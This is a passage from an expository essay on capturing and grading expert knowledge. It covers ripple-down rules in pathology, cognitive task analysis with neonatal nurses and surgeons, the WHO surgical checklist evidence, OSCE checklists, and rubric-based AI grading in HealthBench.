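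Paul Compton, who worked on the system, came to think that the engineers had misunderstood what experts were telling them. In *Diabetes expert systems*, Compton and Jansen (1990) argued that experts justify why a decision is correct and never report how they reached it. These justifications vary with the situation and are "accurate and adequate" in context, but problems arise when an engineer takes them out of it.

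A pathologist may cite a high TSH to explain why she thinks a patient's thyroid is underactive rather than normal. Recovery from a serious illness can also raise TSH for a while, so if someone asks how she ruled that out, she may cite an earlier test that was already abnormal. Both answers are good, but if an engineer turns the first into the rule "if TSH is high, the thyroid is underactive", the system will give the wrong comment for a convalescent patient whose TSH is temporarily high.

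Compton and Jansen's "never" is too strong, since people doing mental arithmetic aloud can report their intermediate results, and the two were generalising from the maintenance of one system. Their account fits quick recognition better than step-by-step calculation. On their account, the expert in Feigenbaum and McCorduck's story kept contradicting his own rules because each new case gave him a different alternative to argue against.

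### Correcting a rule without changing it

Compton and Jansen's remedy was a method called ripple-down rules. The expert reviews the program's conclusions as part of her normal work. When she finds a wrong one, she attaches an exception to the faulty rule and leaves the rule itself unchanged. The program stores each rule with the case that prompted it, known as the cornerstone case, and shows her that case when she writes an exception to the rule.

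Gaines and Compton work through an example from the GARVAN-ES1 data, which uses numbers instead of names for diagnoses. Case 41 is a woman with low T3, a low free thyroxine index (a measure of T4) and high TSH. The program starts with the default conclusion, "no thyroid disorder". It checks a rule that requires high T3, which doesn't apply. The next rule it checks gives diagnosis 32 if T3 and the index are both low, which they are. An exception to that rule changes the diagnosis to 11 if TSH is high, as it is here. The program's final answer is therefore 11, but the correct diagnosis is 15.

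The expert now compares the new patient with case 25, the cornerstone case for the exception.

| | Case 25 (stored) | Case 41 (new) |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | Low | Low |
| Free thyroxine index | Low | Low |
| TSH | High | High |
| Borderline TSH entry | Missing | High |
| Marked as sick | No | Yes |
| Marked as ovulatory | Yes | No |
| Correct diagnosis | 11 | 15 |

The last three features distinguish the two women. The expert can use any or all of them, and she chooses whether the patient is sick. The program adds an exception below the TSH rule that gives diagnosis 15 if the patient is sick. Case 41 now gets diagnosis 15, and case 25 keeps diagnosis 11 because that patient wasn't sick. The program never checks the new exception for a sick patient with the same low T3 and low index but a normal TSH, so her diagnosis doesn't change either.

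The rule "If the patient is sick, the diagnosis is 15" makes sense only below the rules about T3, the index and TSH, which supply the context that the expert took for granted. She didn't have to define diagnosis 15 or explain how she recognised it. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* justifies this on the grounds that experts are usually good at judging cases but not at providing knowledge in abstract form.

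The method doesn't guarantee that she picks the right feature. The two cases are equally consistent with a rule about ovulation, and a bad choice is discovered only when a later patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Checking the stored case doesn't protect patients whose cases nobody stored. Since an exception works only in one place, the expert may have to add the same knowledge again elsewhere. Richards reports that two or three corrections are usually enough in practice.

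When Compton rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form, about 550 simpler rules replaced the original 650, and the rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the rebuild could draw on years of already diagnosed cases.

A computer can also derive ripple-down rules from diagnosed cases without asking an expert to choose the features. But Gaines and Compton point out that it can use only the features already in the database, whereas an expert who can't tell two cases apart can add a new feature. The expert's choices may also work better on unfamiliar material. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes an IBM project to clean up Indian street addresses. Ripple-down rules and two statistical learning methods did about equally well on addresses from the region used to develop them, but the rules did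 much better on addresses from all over India. The suggested explanation is that the rule writers knew what an address should look like.

Exceptions can also correct a program that isn't made of rules. *Paul Compton's home page* describes systems that accept a machine-learning model's answer unless an expert has added a rule that overrides it for that kind of case. People do something similar when they add a line to a language-model agent's instruction file after the agent makes a mistake, though they usually have no stored case to check the line against.

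### Ripple-down rules in pathology laboratories

The first system of this kind in routine use was PEIRS, which commented on chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist built its roughly 2,000 rules, about 1,800 of them after the system went into service. It commented on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 reports a day. The hospital stopped using it because a new information system couldn't send it cases and receive its comments.

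PEIRS could give only one conclusion for each case, which was awkward for patients with several problems. Later systems allow several. Members of the PEIRS group founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell them to laboratories, and the number of users grew:

| System | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| PEIRS, 1991–1995 | About 2,000 rules | Comments on about 100 reports a day |
| Pacific Knowledge Systems, by 2009 | About 100 knowledge bases at 14 laboratories | About 30 million reports in total |
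| Pacific Knowledge Systems, later figures | Over 800 knowledge bases at more than 90 sites | Over 28 million reports a year |

The 2009 figures come from Richards, and the others from *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, which also reports that the largest knowledge base has about 16,000 rules. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days of training, and each rule typically takes a minute or two. One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, or roughly 100 hours in total. Building a knowledge base this large would have been impractical if they had needed to check all the old rules each time they added a new one.

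These figures show that experts can put thousands of fine distinctions into rules if they work one case at a time. The figures are weaker evidence that the rules are right, partly because many come from the company's website and Compton owns a small share in the company. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* argued that tools such as ripple-down rules still needed an experiment to test their supporters' claims. A pathologist who approves a comment is also checking the program against her own opinion, and other specialists might disagree with her as often as MYCIN's evaluators disagreed with the Stanford faculty. Evidence about patients is more convincing. In one study, laboratory comments that specifically suggested referral to a specialist led to the detection of more people with familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition that causes high cholesterol.

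The company's customers now issue more than 80 per cent of their patient-specific reports without a person checking them. This saves a lot of work and suggests the laboratories trust the rules. But the method depends on an expert noticing a wrong conclusion, so a mistake in an unchecked report may never lead anyone to add an exception to the rules unless the doctor who receives it complains.

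## Interviewing nurses and surgeons about what they do

A pathologist correcting a ripple-down rule has two patients' results in front of her and only has to say how they differ. Interviewers rarely have such records to show a nurse or surgeon, so they often ask for a case from memory. Their methods are part of cognitive task analysis, which uses interviews and observation to find the cues and decisions behind skilled work. Researchers have also used it with firefighters, soldiers, managers and mathematics tutors, and they turned the tutors' decisions into a three-step framework for language models.

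### The critical decision method

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues published the critical decision method in 1989. It builds on an older interview method, the critical incident technique, which asked people what they had done in a particular event. Klein's group added questions about what people had noticed and thought. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes how the interviewer and expert go over the same story four times. An invented interview with a nurse on a ward for newborn babies shows what each pass adds.

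First, the nurse chooses a difficult incident in which she made the decisions herself and her actions affected the outcome. She picks a night when she suspected that a premature baby had an infection. She tells the story from start to finish, and the interviewer speaks only to bring her back if she starts talking about other babies. When she finishes, he asks whether anything important happened before or after the events she described.

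Next, the interviewer tells the story back to her. He warns her that his notes probably contain mistakes, which makes it easier for her to correct them. Together they draw a timeline and mark the points where she decided something or changed her mind. Power and Alison asked the emergency commanders they interviewed to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and pick out its key scenes.

They then go through the timeline again, stopping at each marked point. The interviewer asks what she noticed, what it meant to her, what she expected, what she was trying to achieve, what else she considered and what she was unsure about. Suppose she had said that at two o'clock she "didn't like the look of him". Now she remembers that he had turned greyer since midnight and hadn't fussed when she changed his nappy. She had wondered whether he was just cold, but his incubator was warm. By asking about her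 vague phrase, the interviewer has learned two cues, another possible explanation and her reason for rejecting it.

The interviewer finishes with "what if" questions, asking what a novice would have done, what the nurse would change with hindsight and what advice she would give someone in the same position. She might answer that a new nurse would have been glad to have such a quiet baby. Experts easily forget to mention what has become obvious to them, and imagining a beginner's mistake can remind them.

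These interviews take time, and the interviewer has to know the job well enough to follow the answers. Power and Alison recorded more than 51 hours of interviews with 31 commanders. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* describes a simpler version that Militello and Hutton published in 1998. The expert breaks a task into three to six steps and identifies which need difficult judgements. The interviewer asks for examples from those steps, such as a time when the expert noticed something that others had missed, and then takes the expert through a made-up scenario. Militello and Hutton accepted that this method would be less powerful, but graduate students could learn it.

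### Why interviewers ask about one incident

If someone asks a nurse how she can tell that a baby is getting ill, she may just recite a textbook, which is the risk that Ericsson and Simon saw in general questions. Asking about a particular night helps her recall details, because remembering a nappy change may remind her how limp the baby's legs were. It also brings out the context needed to interpret a cue. Sleepiness is a stronger sign of illness in a baby who was lively at midnight than in one who always sleeps.

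The method still has weaknesses as a form of self-report. The incident may be years old, and the nurse knows how it ended, so she may remember the signs that turned out to matter and forget the rest. She also has to infer rather than remember when she explains what a cue meant or what a novice would have done. The interviewer isn't supposed to correct for this. Brown and colleagues write that researchers using these methods assume it isn't their job to judge whether the expert chose well. The interviews therefore produce a list of possible cues, and researchers need other evidence to show that the expert used them or that they work.

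### Early signs of infection in newborn babies

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can develop quickly in a premature baby. Experienced nurses sometimes suspect it before laboratory tests confirm it, but many attribute this to intuition. In 1993 Crandall and Getchell-Reiter reported on interviews with 17 nurses who had an average of 13 years' experience, including about eight years in neonatal intensive care. Each nurse first described, in as much detail as she could, an incident in which she believed she had made a real difference to a baby's condition. The interviewers then went back over the incident using questions from the critical decision method.

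When questioned, the nurses described significantly more signs of illness than they had mentioned unprompted. Their first accounts had often left out the cues they relied on or described them only vaguely. Together they named 70 cues to infection, 25 of which did not appear in the medical or nursing literature of the time. Crandall and a colleague, Gamblian, also turned the findings into a guide to recognising the early signs of sepsis.

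The free account always came first, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the questions and how much from going over the story again. A fairer comparison would have included other nurses who had an ordinary interview of the same length.

It is also unclear whether the 25 new cues are real signs that researchers had overlooked or beliefs that nurses had picked up from one another. The plan was for experienced and novice nurses to judge whether the resulting profile of nurses' decisions was valid and useful, according to the summary of a grant that Grantome, a research funding database, links to the 1993 paper. Their approval would show that the profile matched what nurses believe, but they could all be wrong about the same cue.

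### Necrotising enterocolitis

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes a study of how nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel becomes inflamed and dies. It kills 20 to 40 per cent of the babies who get it, and its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Militello also published this work with Lim.

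She interviewed 14 nurses whose managers considered them experts and five who had spent one to three years in neonatal intensive care. Each nurse described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers then asked for a false alarm and for a case she had missed or mistaken for something else. Analysts divided the stories at each point where the nurse's view of the baby changed, which gave 117 assessments. They recorded the cues she mentioned and how worried she was.

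Nursing textbooks already listed the common signs, but often didn't separate early signs from late ones. Militello's main contribution was to group the signs and describe how nurses responded to different combinations.

| Signs | Examples | What experienced nurses do |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs in the gut | Growing girth, fluid left in the stomach, hidden blood in the stool, vomiting | After one or two, begin to suspect the disease and look for more signs |
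| Signs of infection | Change in colour or activity, more pauses in breathing, unstable temperature, "look of the baby" | If there are also two or more early gut signs, usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge |
| Late signs in the gut | Hard or discoloured abdomen, no bowel sounds, visible blood in the stool | After any one of them, call a doctor at once |

One entry, "look of the baby", is the kind of phrase the interviews were supposed to explain. Either the nurses couldn't break it down any further or the interviewers didn't press them enough.

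Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses. She suggests that the less experienced group had too much experience, since all of them had been nurses for at least two years. The interviews may also have missed whatever made the other group experts. Five people are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

### Whether the cues predict illness

Nobody appears to have recorded these cues in a large group of sick and well babies and then checked which ones predicted sepsis or necrotising enterocolitis. The interviews can't replace such a study. Militello's counts show which signs nurses mentioned at each level of worry. Growing girth, for example, came up in 29 per cent of the least worried assessments, about 45 per cent of those in the two middle levels and 19 per cent of the most worried. In the lens model, these counts describe how the judge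 uses the cues, but not how the cues relate to outcomes.

A cue can be present in most sick babies and still be a poor guide to which babies are sick. Suppose 50 babies in 1,000 develop the disease and 40 of them show a certain sign first. If 30 per cent of the other 950 babies also show it at some point, that adds 285 false alarms. Only 40 of the 325 babies with the sign, or 12 per cent, have the disease. These numbers are invented, but Militello says all the early signs are likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay in intensive care. This is why the nurses looked for combinations of signs, which should produce fewer false alarms, though we would need outcome data to know how many fewer.

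Nursing researchers have not used the critical decision method much. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a conference presentation, reports a search that found 11 articles about only eight separate studies. More recently, *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) used critical decision interviews to write realistic scenarios for teaching student nurses about sepsis, and relied on agreement among a panel of sepsis leaders to decide what the course should contain.

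### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Surgeons often teach by talking trainees through a procedure, so researchers can compare what they say while teaching with what they say in an interview. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) did this for colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. They filmed three colorectal surgeons at the University of Southern California, all known in their department as outstanding teachers, as each performed the procedure in front of a junior resident who only watched. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible.

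Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and then answered detailed questions from an interviewer who had reviewed the films. The interviewer used the answers to write a list of 26 essential steps and another of essential decisions. The researchers then checked how many items each surgeon had covered while teaching. They scored the steps twice, first counting any mention of what to do and then counting only explanations of how to do it.

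| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. Surgeon B's score of 25 per cent suggests that it was 16, because 25 per cent is four out of 16 but isn't possible with 14.

In a later experiment at the same university, researchers studied cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), they filmed three experts teaching the operation and then interviewed them. They also interviewed three other surgeons and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 items.

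| Kind of item | Number on the list | Average share omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts explained how to perform only 13 per cent of the actions. In their own interviews they described an average of 20 of the 46 items before the interviewer prompted them and 31 afterwards.

### How researchers build a "gold standard"

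Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) built a list of this kind for the same operation in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the purpose of the operation, the equipment, the reasons for and against doing it, the steps and the decisions. They wrote up each interview and sent it back to the surgeon for correction. Then they merged the corrected accounts into one document, which all six surgeons reviewed.

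This procedure catches misunderstandings and fills gaps that one surgeon would have left. But surgeons may do the operation differently, so a merged list can contain steps that some of them never take. A surgeon scored against such a list loses marks for leaving out a colleague's habit.

In the 2014 experiment, the average expert covered about 18 of the 46 items while teaching, and described only 31 when prompted in an interview afterwards. The average expert therefore left out 60 per cent of the full list while teaching, but only about 40 per cent of the items they could describe when prompted, assuming that everything said while teaching came up again in the interview. The lower figure comes closer to measuring what the teachers knew but left out.

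The problem is worse in the colonoscopy study. A single analyst wrote the list from interviews with the same three surgeons whose teaching the researchers were scoring. Anything the surgeons mentioned only in the interviews therefore counted as an omission from their teaching, but the study could not detect anything the interviews left out. A list drawn only from what they said while teaching would have made the interviews look incomplete instead.

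The right length for such a list is also unclear. For *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* (2015), Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues had 20 specialists think aloud during colonoscopies and arrived at 27 components of competence. They mention other lists with 14, 19 and 25 items, some meant for grading trainees. These lists divide up the skill differently, so the same percentage means different things on different lists.

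### Where the figure of 70 per cent comes from

People who promote these interviews often say that experts leave out about 70 per cent of what they know. In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, which describes a training course, Yates, Feldon and Clark apply the figure to the decisions experts make, but give no data for it.

It most likely comes from a 1994 study of computer programmers by Chao and Salvendy, which Sullivan and colleagues cite as evidence that experts make errors when they describe a task. Clark and his colleagues have summarised the study elsewhere. No single programmer could describe more than 41 per cent of the steps in diagnosing faults, 53 per cent of those in debugging or 29 per cent of those in interpreting programs. Even the best programmer therefore left out 71 per cent of the steps in interpreting programs. When the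 researchers pooled the answers of six programmers, coverage of the three tasks rose to 87, 88 and 62 per cent.

The surgical studies gave the 70 per cent figure some support, but mainly for certain kinds of knowledge. The cricothyrotomy teachers left out 73 per cent of the decisions, although there were only five in total. The colonoscopy teachers left out an average of about 65 per cent. No study has established 70 per cent as a general rate for experts. Each experiment had only three surgeons, so one unusually talkative teacher could have changed the averages considerably.

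### Whether surgeons have forgotten what they don't say

Sullivan and colleagues think the omissions occur because experts lose access to some of their knowledge with practice, much as in Anderson's theory of knowledge compilation. The interview is supposed to recover that knowledge.

Some omissions have simpler explanations. The 26 steps include getting the patient's consent, checking that the equipment works and lubricating the instrument. A surgeon who doesn't mention consent still knows that patients have to give it. The resident was also in the room and could see much of what was happening. Sullivan and colleagues tried to rule out deliberate omissions by asking each surgeon to describe the whole procedure afterwards, but the published scores cover only what the surgeons said while teaching.

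The interviews suggest that experts keep some access to what they know. Prompting raised the cricothyrotomy experts' average from 20 items to 31, and they either could have stated the extra 11 all along or worked them out on the spot. In the first case, the knowledge was relational in Collins's sense, like the location that Carlson marked for Biederman, and asking was enough to get it. In the second, the surgeons were reconstructing the procedure from their medical knowledge, which might produce a sensible instruction without describing what they do. Comparing the interviews with film of the surgeons' hands could help distinguish recall from reconstruction.

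Omitted decisions are harder to explain away. One item on the colonoscopy checklist is to determine how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A trainee can't see this judgement, so a surgeon who doesn't mention it has left out something important. But the checklist item doesn't explain how to make the judgement either, so even a description that includes every decision in a procedure can leave out the cues surgeons use to make them.

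The endoscopists in Zupanc and colleagues' study did put some of those cues into words as they worked. One knew the tube had looped because pushing it no longer moved the picture on the screen by the same amount. Another said the tube felt almost as if it "clunks" when it straightened out. A beginner could watch for the first cue immediately, but would probably need to handle the instrument to recognise the second.

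### Whether the interviews improve training

A list of steps could be useful for teaching even if it may be incomplete, and the evidence on transfer to learners is more encouraging than the evidence on completeness. In 2013 Tofel-Grehl and Feldon pooled 20 comparisons of training based on cognitive task analysis with other training. The average effect, which Brown and colleagues also report, was 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner trained this way did better than about 81 per cent of learners in the comparison courses. The effect varied widely with the kind of interview and the setting, so the average is a poor predictor of any one course's effect.

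In one of the randomised trials, Campbell and colleagues assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to one of two courses on cricothyrotomy. Both included a lecture with slides, a demonstration and guided practice on a model, and the ordinary slides already described the operation step by step. For 12 of the learners, the instructor used slides and a script based on the interviews with the six surgeons, and these learners had a written aid during practice. Five surgeons who didn't know which course each learner had taken then watched them operate on a model.

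The learners taught from the interviews scored 17.75 out of 19 on average, and the others scored 15.14. The difference is about 1.1 standard deviations and is unlikely to be due to chance. The learners taught from the interviews were also more confident, especially about recognising when not to operate, where they rated themselves 9.0 out of 10 and the others rated themselves 5.1. The two groups did not differ significantly on a written test of the actions and decisions.

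The trial has some important weaknesses. The raters used a checklist taken from the same interviews as the course, so one group had practised the steps that earned marks. If the interviewed surgeons had included a useless step, learners who performed it would still have gained a point. One of those surgeons also taught the interview-based course, while the other group had a different teacher. Some of the figures are inconsistent too. One table gives the group sizes as 10 and 21 instead of 12 and 14, and the average scores on the final written test are close to or above 17, the maximum given for the matching first test.

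An earlier trial used a measure that didn't depend on a checklist. In 2004 Velmahos and colleagues randomly assigned new surgical interns to either a laboratory course based on cognitive task analysis or the usual apprenticeship. When placing a tube in a large vein, those who took the course needed an average of 3.3 attempts to find the vein, compared with 6.4 for the others. But the comparison group hadn't taken any laboratory course, so the extra practice may have helped more than the interviews did.

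Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, identify a general problem with the earlier research, which is that the courses being compared differed in design as well as in the source of their content. A cleaner trial would give both groups the same teacher, the same amount of practice and the same kind of written aid. An expert would write one group's aid unassisted, and the other group's would come from interviews. The learners would then operate while the researchers measured something that neither version had defined, such as how long it took to get air into the model's lungs.

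## Checklists and rubrics in surgery, examinations and AI grading

A checklist can remind a skilled person of steps she might skip or help an examiner judge how skilled someone is. Campbell and colleagues used lists taken from interviews in both ways, as an aid for learners and as a scoresheet for raters. A reminder can leave out most of a skill and still work because its user already has the skill, but a grading list has to replace an expert's judgement, so anything it leaves out has no effect on the score.

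### A checklist for people who can already operate

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008. The team goes through 19 items aloud at three points in an operation, which Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) set out in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*:

- Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, consent and allergies. They also check that someone has marked the site, assessed the airway and prepared for heavy bleeding.
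- Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.
- Before the patient leaves the room, the nurse confirms that the needle, sponge and instrument counts are complete and that any specimen has the right label. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

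Nobody could learn to operate from this list. It doesn't explain how to cut or sew, and the item on the airway doesn't explain how to assess one. The surgeon has to work out for herself which steps are critical for this patient. The list gives her a moment to tell the others about them, since they might not have known to ask. In Collins's terms, it draws out relational knowledge but doesn't capture the rest of the skill.

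Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Toronto, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

Most of the improvement in care came from doing familiar things more reliably. All the hospitals already had antibiotics, but the share of patients who received them at the right time rose from 56 to 83 per cent. Teams still skipped steps, and only 57 per cent of patients received all six of the safety measures that the researchers tracked, up from 34 per cent before the change.

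The results from individual hospitals are harder to explain. At one, the share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent, as one would expect. At another, teams already carried out all six measures for 94 per cent of patients, and that figure didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The new briefings may have helped there, but the researchers couldn't measure how well teams carried them out. Because the study had no comparison hospitals, they also couldn't rule out a cause unrelated to the checklist.

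### Why Ontario saw no clear benefit

In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began publishing how often each hospital used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The figures are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, which allows for a modest benefit but rules out a halving like the one in the eight hospitals.

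One explanation is that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without holding the conversations. By their own reports, hospitals used the list in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial on the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province didn't require team training.

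Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist for only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death fell sharply for those patients but not for the others. This is weaker evidence for completing the checklist than it looks, because teams are more likely to skip it in an emergency, when patients are also more likely to die. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026) found no completed checklist for 38 per cent of emergency operations at a Nepalese neurosurgical centre. In Ontario, more than 4 per cent of emergency patients died, several times the overall rate.

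Haynes and his colleague Atul Gawande debated Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick in 2019, in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Haynes and Gawande objected that the Ontario study had measured outcomes too soon and had included many minor outpatient procedures, which are rarely fatal. Neither objection is very convincing, because Haynes and Gawande had counted outcomes from the first week of checklist use in their own study, and the death rate among Ontario's inpatients didn't fall significantly either, going from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent.

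The evidence for the surgical checklist was better in places that supported it with training. In Scotland, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39 per cent during a safety programme that emphasised the checklist, while there was no comparable fall among patients who had no operation. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 per cent at hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but there was no effect across the state as a whole. Urbach and Dimick objected that hospitals able to finish such a programme differ from the rest in many ways. Haynes and Gawande accepted that capable teams benefit most, but argued that even those teams need tools.

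A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran one in two Norwegian hospitals, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Groups started using the checklist at different times in random order (a stepped-wedge design), so those still waiting served as the comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 to 12.4 per cent, according to Haugen (2018). Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, which could have been chance. Urbach and Dimick point out that the staff knew who was using the list and that the analysis left out patients whose teams hadn't complied, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

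*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. On balance, the checklist probably prevents some complications when teams carry it out properly, but the evidence that it halves deaths is weak. Hospitals may be able to improve how teams use it. *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* reports that teams at two academic hospitals completed more of the items after the hospitals redesigned and reintroduced their checklists.

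### How a novice can outscore an expert

Medical schools often test students with an objective structured clinical examination, in which each student examines or interviews a series of patients, usually played by actors. An examiner may tick off the student's actions on a checklist, give an overall rating, or do both.

Hodges and colleagues (1999) compared yes-or-no checklists with overall ratings in *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*. They had 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each conduct two 15-minute interviews with standardised patients. The experienced doctors scored significantly higher than the other two groups on the overall ratings, but significantly lower on the checklists.

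A student can score higher than an experienced doctor on a checklist, as an invented case shows. A patient complains of tiredness, and the checklist has 20 questions that a doctor might ask. The student doesn't know what is wrong, so she works through everything she has learned to ask about, including diet, travel and family history, and covers 16 of the questions. When the patient mentions waking at four every morning, she writes it down and moves on. An experienced doctor hears the same remark, suspects depression and spends most of the interview on the patient's mood and safety. He asks only nine of the listed questions, so he scores 45 per cent, compared with the student's 80 per cent.

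The checklist records whether a candidate asked a question but not why she asked it or what she did with the answer. It also gives credit for questions that the previous answer has made pointless. Giving every item one point weights them equally, which worked well in Dawes's prediction tasks because researchers knew whether each cue predicted a better or worse outcome. The number of questions asked has no such fixed relationship to skill, since asking more may be a sign of skill among beginners but of uncertainty among experts.

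This doesn't prove that the experienced doctors deserved higher marks. The groups didn't differ significantly in diagnostic accuracy, and a confident manner can sway examiners. Some shortcuts are mistakes. The surgical checklist exists because experts leave out steps that matter, and an examiner who admires an expert's efficiency might overlook such an omission. Deciding whether a skipped step was needed requires evidence about what happens to patients when doctors skip it.

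### Better checklists

Later studies have found similar weaknesses in some checklists but not all. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, checklist scores from 144 assessments had poor reliability and correlated only .19 with an overall rating. A nine-item scale of broader competencies correlated .85 with the same rating. The higher correlation may partly reflect a halo effect, since an examiner's good impression of someone can influence both scores. But the competency scale and the overall rating also correlated modestly with a written knowledge test, at .24 and .27, while the checklist did not correlate significantly with it.

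Checklists did better in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians doing ultrasound scans of the heart. Both the checklist and the overall rating distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. Examiners scored each checklist item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no, so they could give credit for doing a step well. The task may also have suited a checklist, because everyone scanned the same healthy person under standard conditions and had little reason to depart from the usual sequence.

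The choice also depends on how the examiner wants to use the result. A candidate can learn more from a list of the views she failed to obtain than from a single mark. But *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that checklists often fail to show whether a poor performance came from a gap in knowledge, skill or reasoning, and that overall ratings are open to bias. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* concludes that no single method is best, though it reports growing evidence that ratings of broad areas, such as communication, are more reliable than checklists.

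Surgeons are now trying to combine checklists and rubrics. Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, describe a method agreed by a European and an American surgical society. Interviews produce a list of steps, and experts vote on whether each one is mandatory, optional or prohibited. They repeat the vote until enough of them agree, with 70 per cent as the suggested threshold. Raters then score areas of competence from one to four, using written descriptions of each score. Marking some steps as optional should keep a surgeon from being penalised for leaving one out with good reason, provided the experts who voted had met such cases.

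### HealthBench

Developers of language models face a similar grading problem. They can check a sum automatically, but a good answer to a medical question may take many forms, and doctors don't have time to read every answer a model gives. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025 by Arora and colleagues, uses 5,000 medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians. A rubric is a written list of grading criteria, often with points. Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many.

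A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good answer should contain, and negative points if it describes something to avoid. The grader, a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible.

The developers tested the grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 decisions in which physicians had judged whether an answer met one of the consensus criteria. They used macro-F1, which is the average of the grader's F1 scores for the two verdicts, "met" and "not met". Each F1 score combines the share of the grader's verdicts of that kind that were right with the share of the physicians' verdicts of that kind that the grader found. Unlike raw agreement, macro-F1 is low for a grader that always chooses "met". If answers meet a criterion 80 times in 100, such a grader agrees with the physicians 80%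 of the time, but its F1 is .89 for "met" and zero for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only .44.

GPT-4.1 scored .709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of the same data and got .707. Physicians don't fully agree with one another either. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), the grader agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the benchmark's seven areas, and was never in the bottom third.

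Other medical benchmarks have run similar checks. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which covers clinical care in China, reports a macro-F1 of .844 against one group of physicians and .808 against another. In *MedRealMM* (2026), three AI graders gave similar average scores, but physicians using the same rubrics scored the answers about 7 points higher, apparently because they were more willing to award positive criteria.

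All these checks measure whether a grader applies the rubric as a physician would, for example when judging whether an answer mentions when to call an ambulance. They leave open whether the answer with the most points is the one a physician would choose for her patient. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of rubric totals with human experts' overall verdicts on the same answers.

Such a comparison might be difficult, because experts' overall verdicts can be unreliable too. *DischargeBench* (2026) tested language models that explain to patients what to do after leaving hospital. Physicians broadly agreed with one another, and with an AI grader, about the general quality of the conversations. But they couldn't reliably agree on which conversations were better (rank correlations were only .21 and .28). When most performances are fairly good, raters can give similar marks without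 agreeing on how to rank them.

### Training a model on rubric scores

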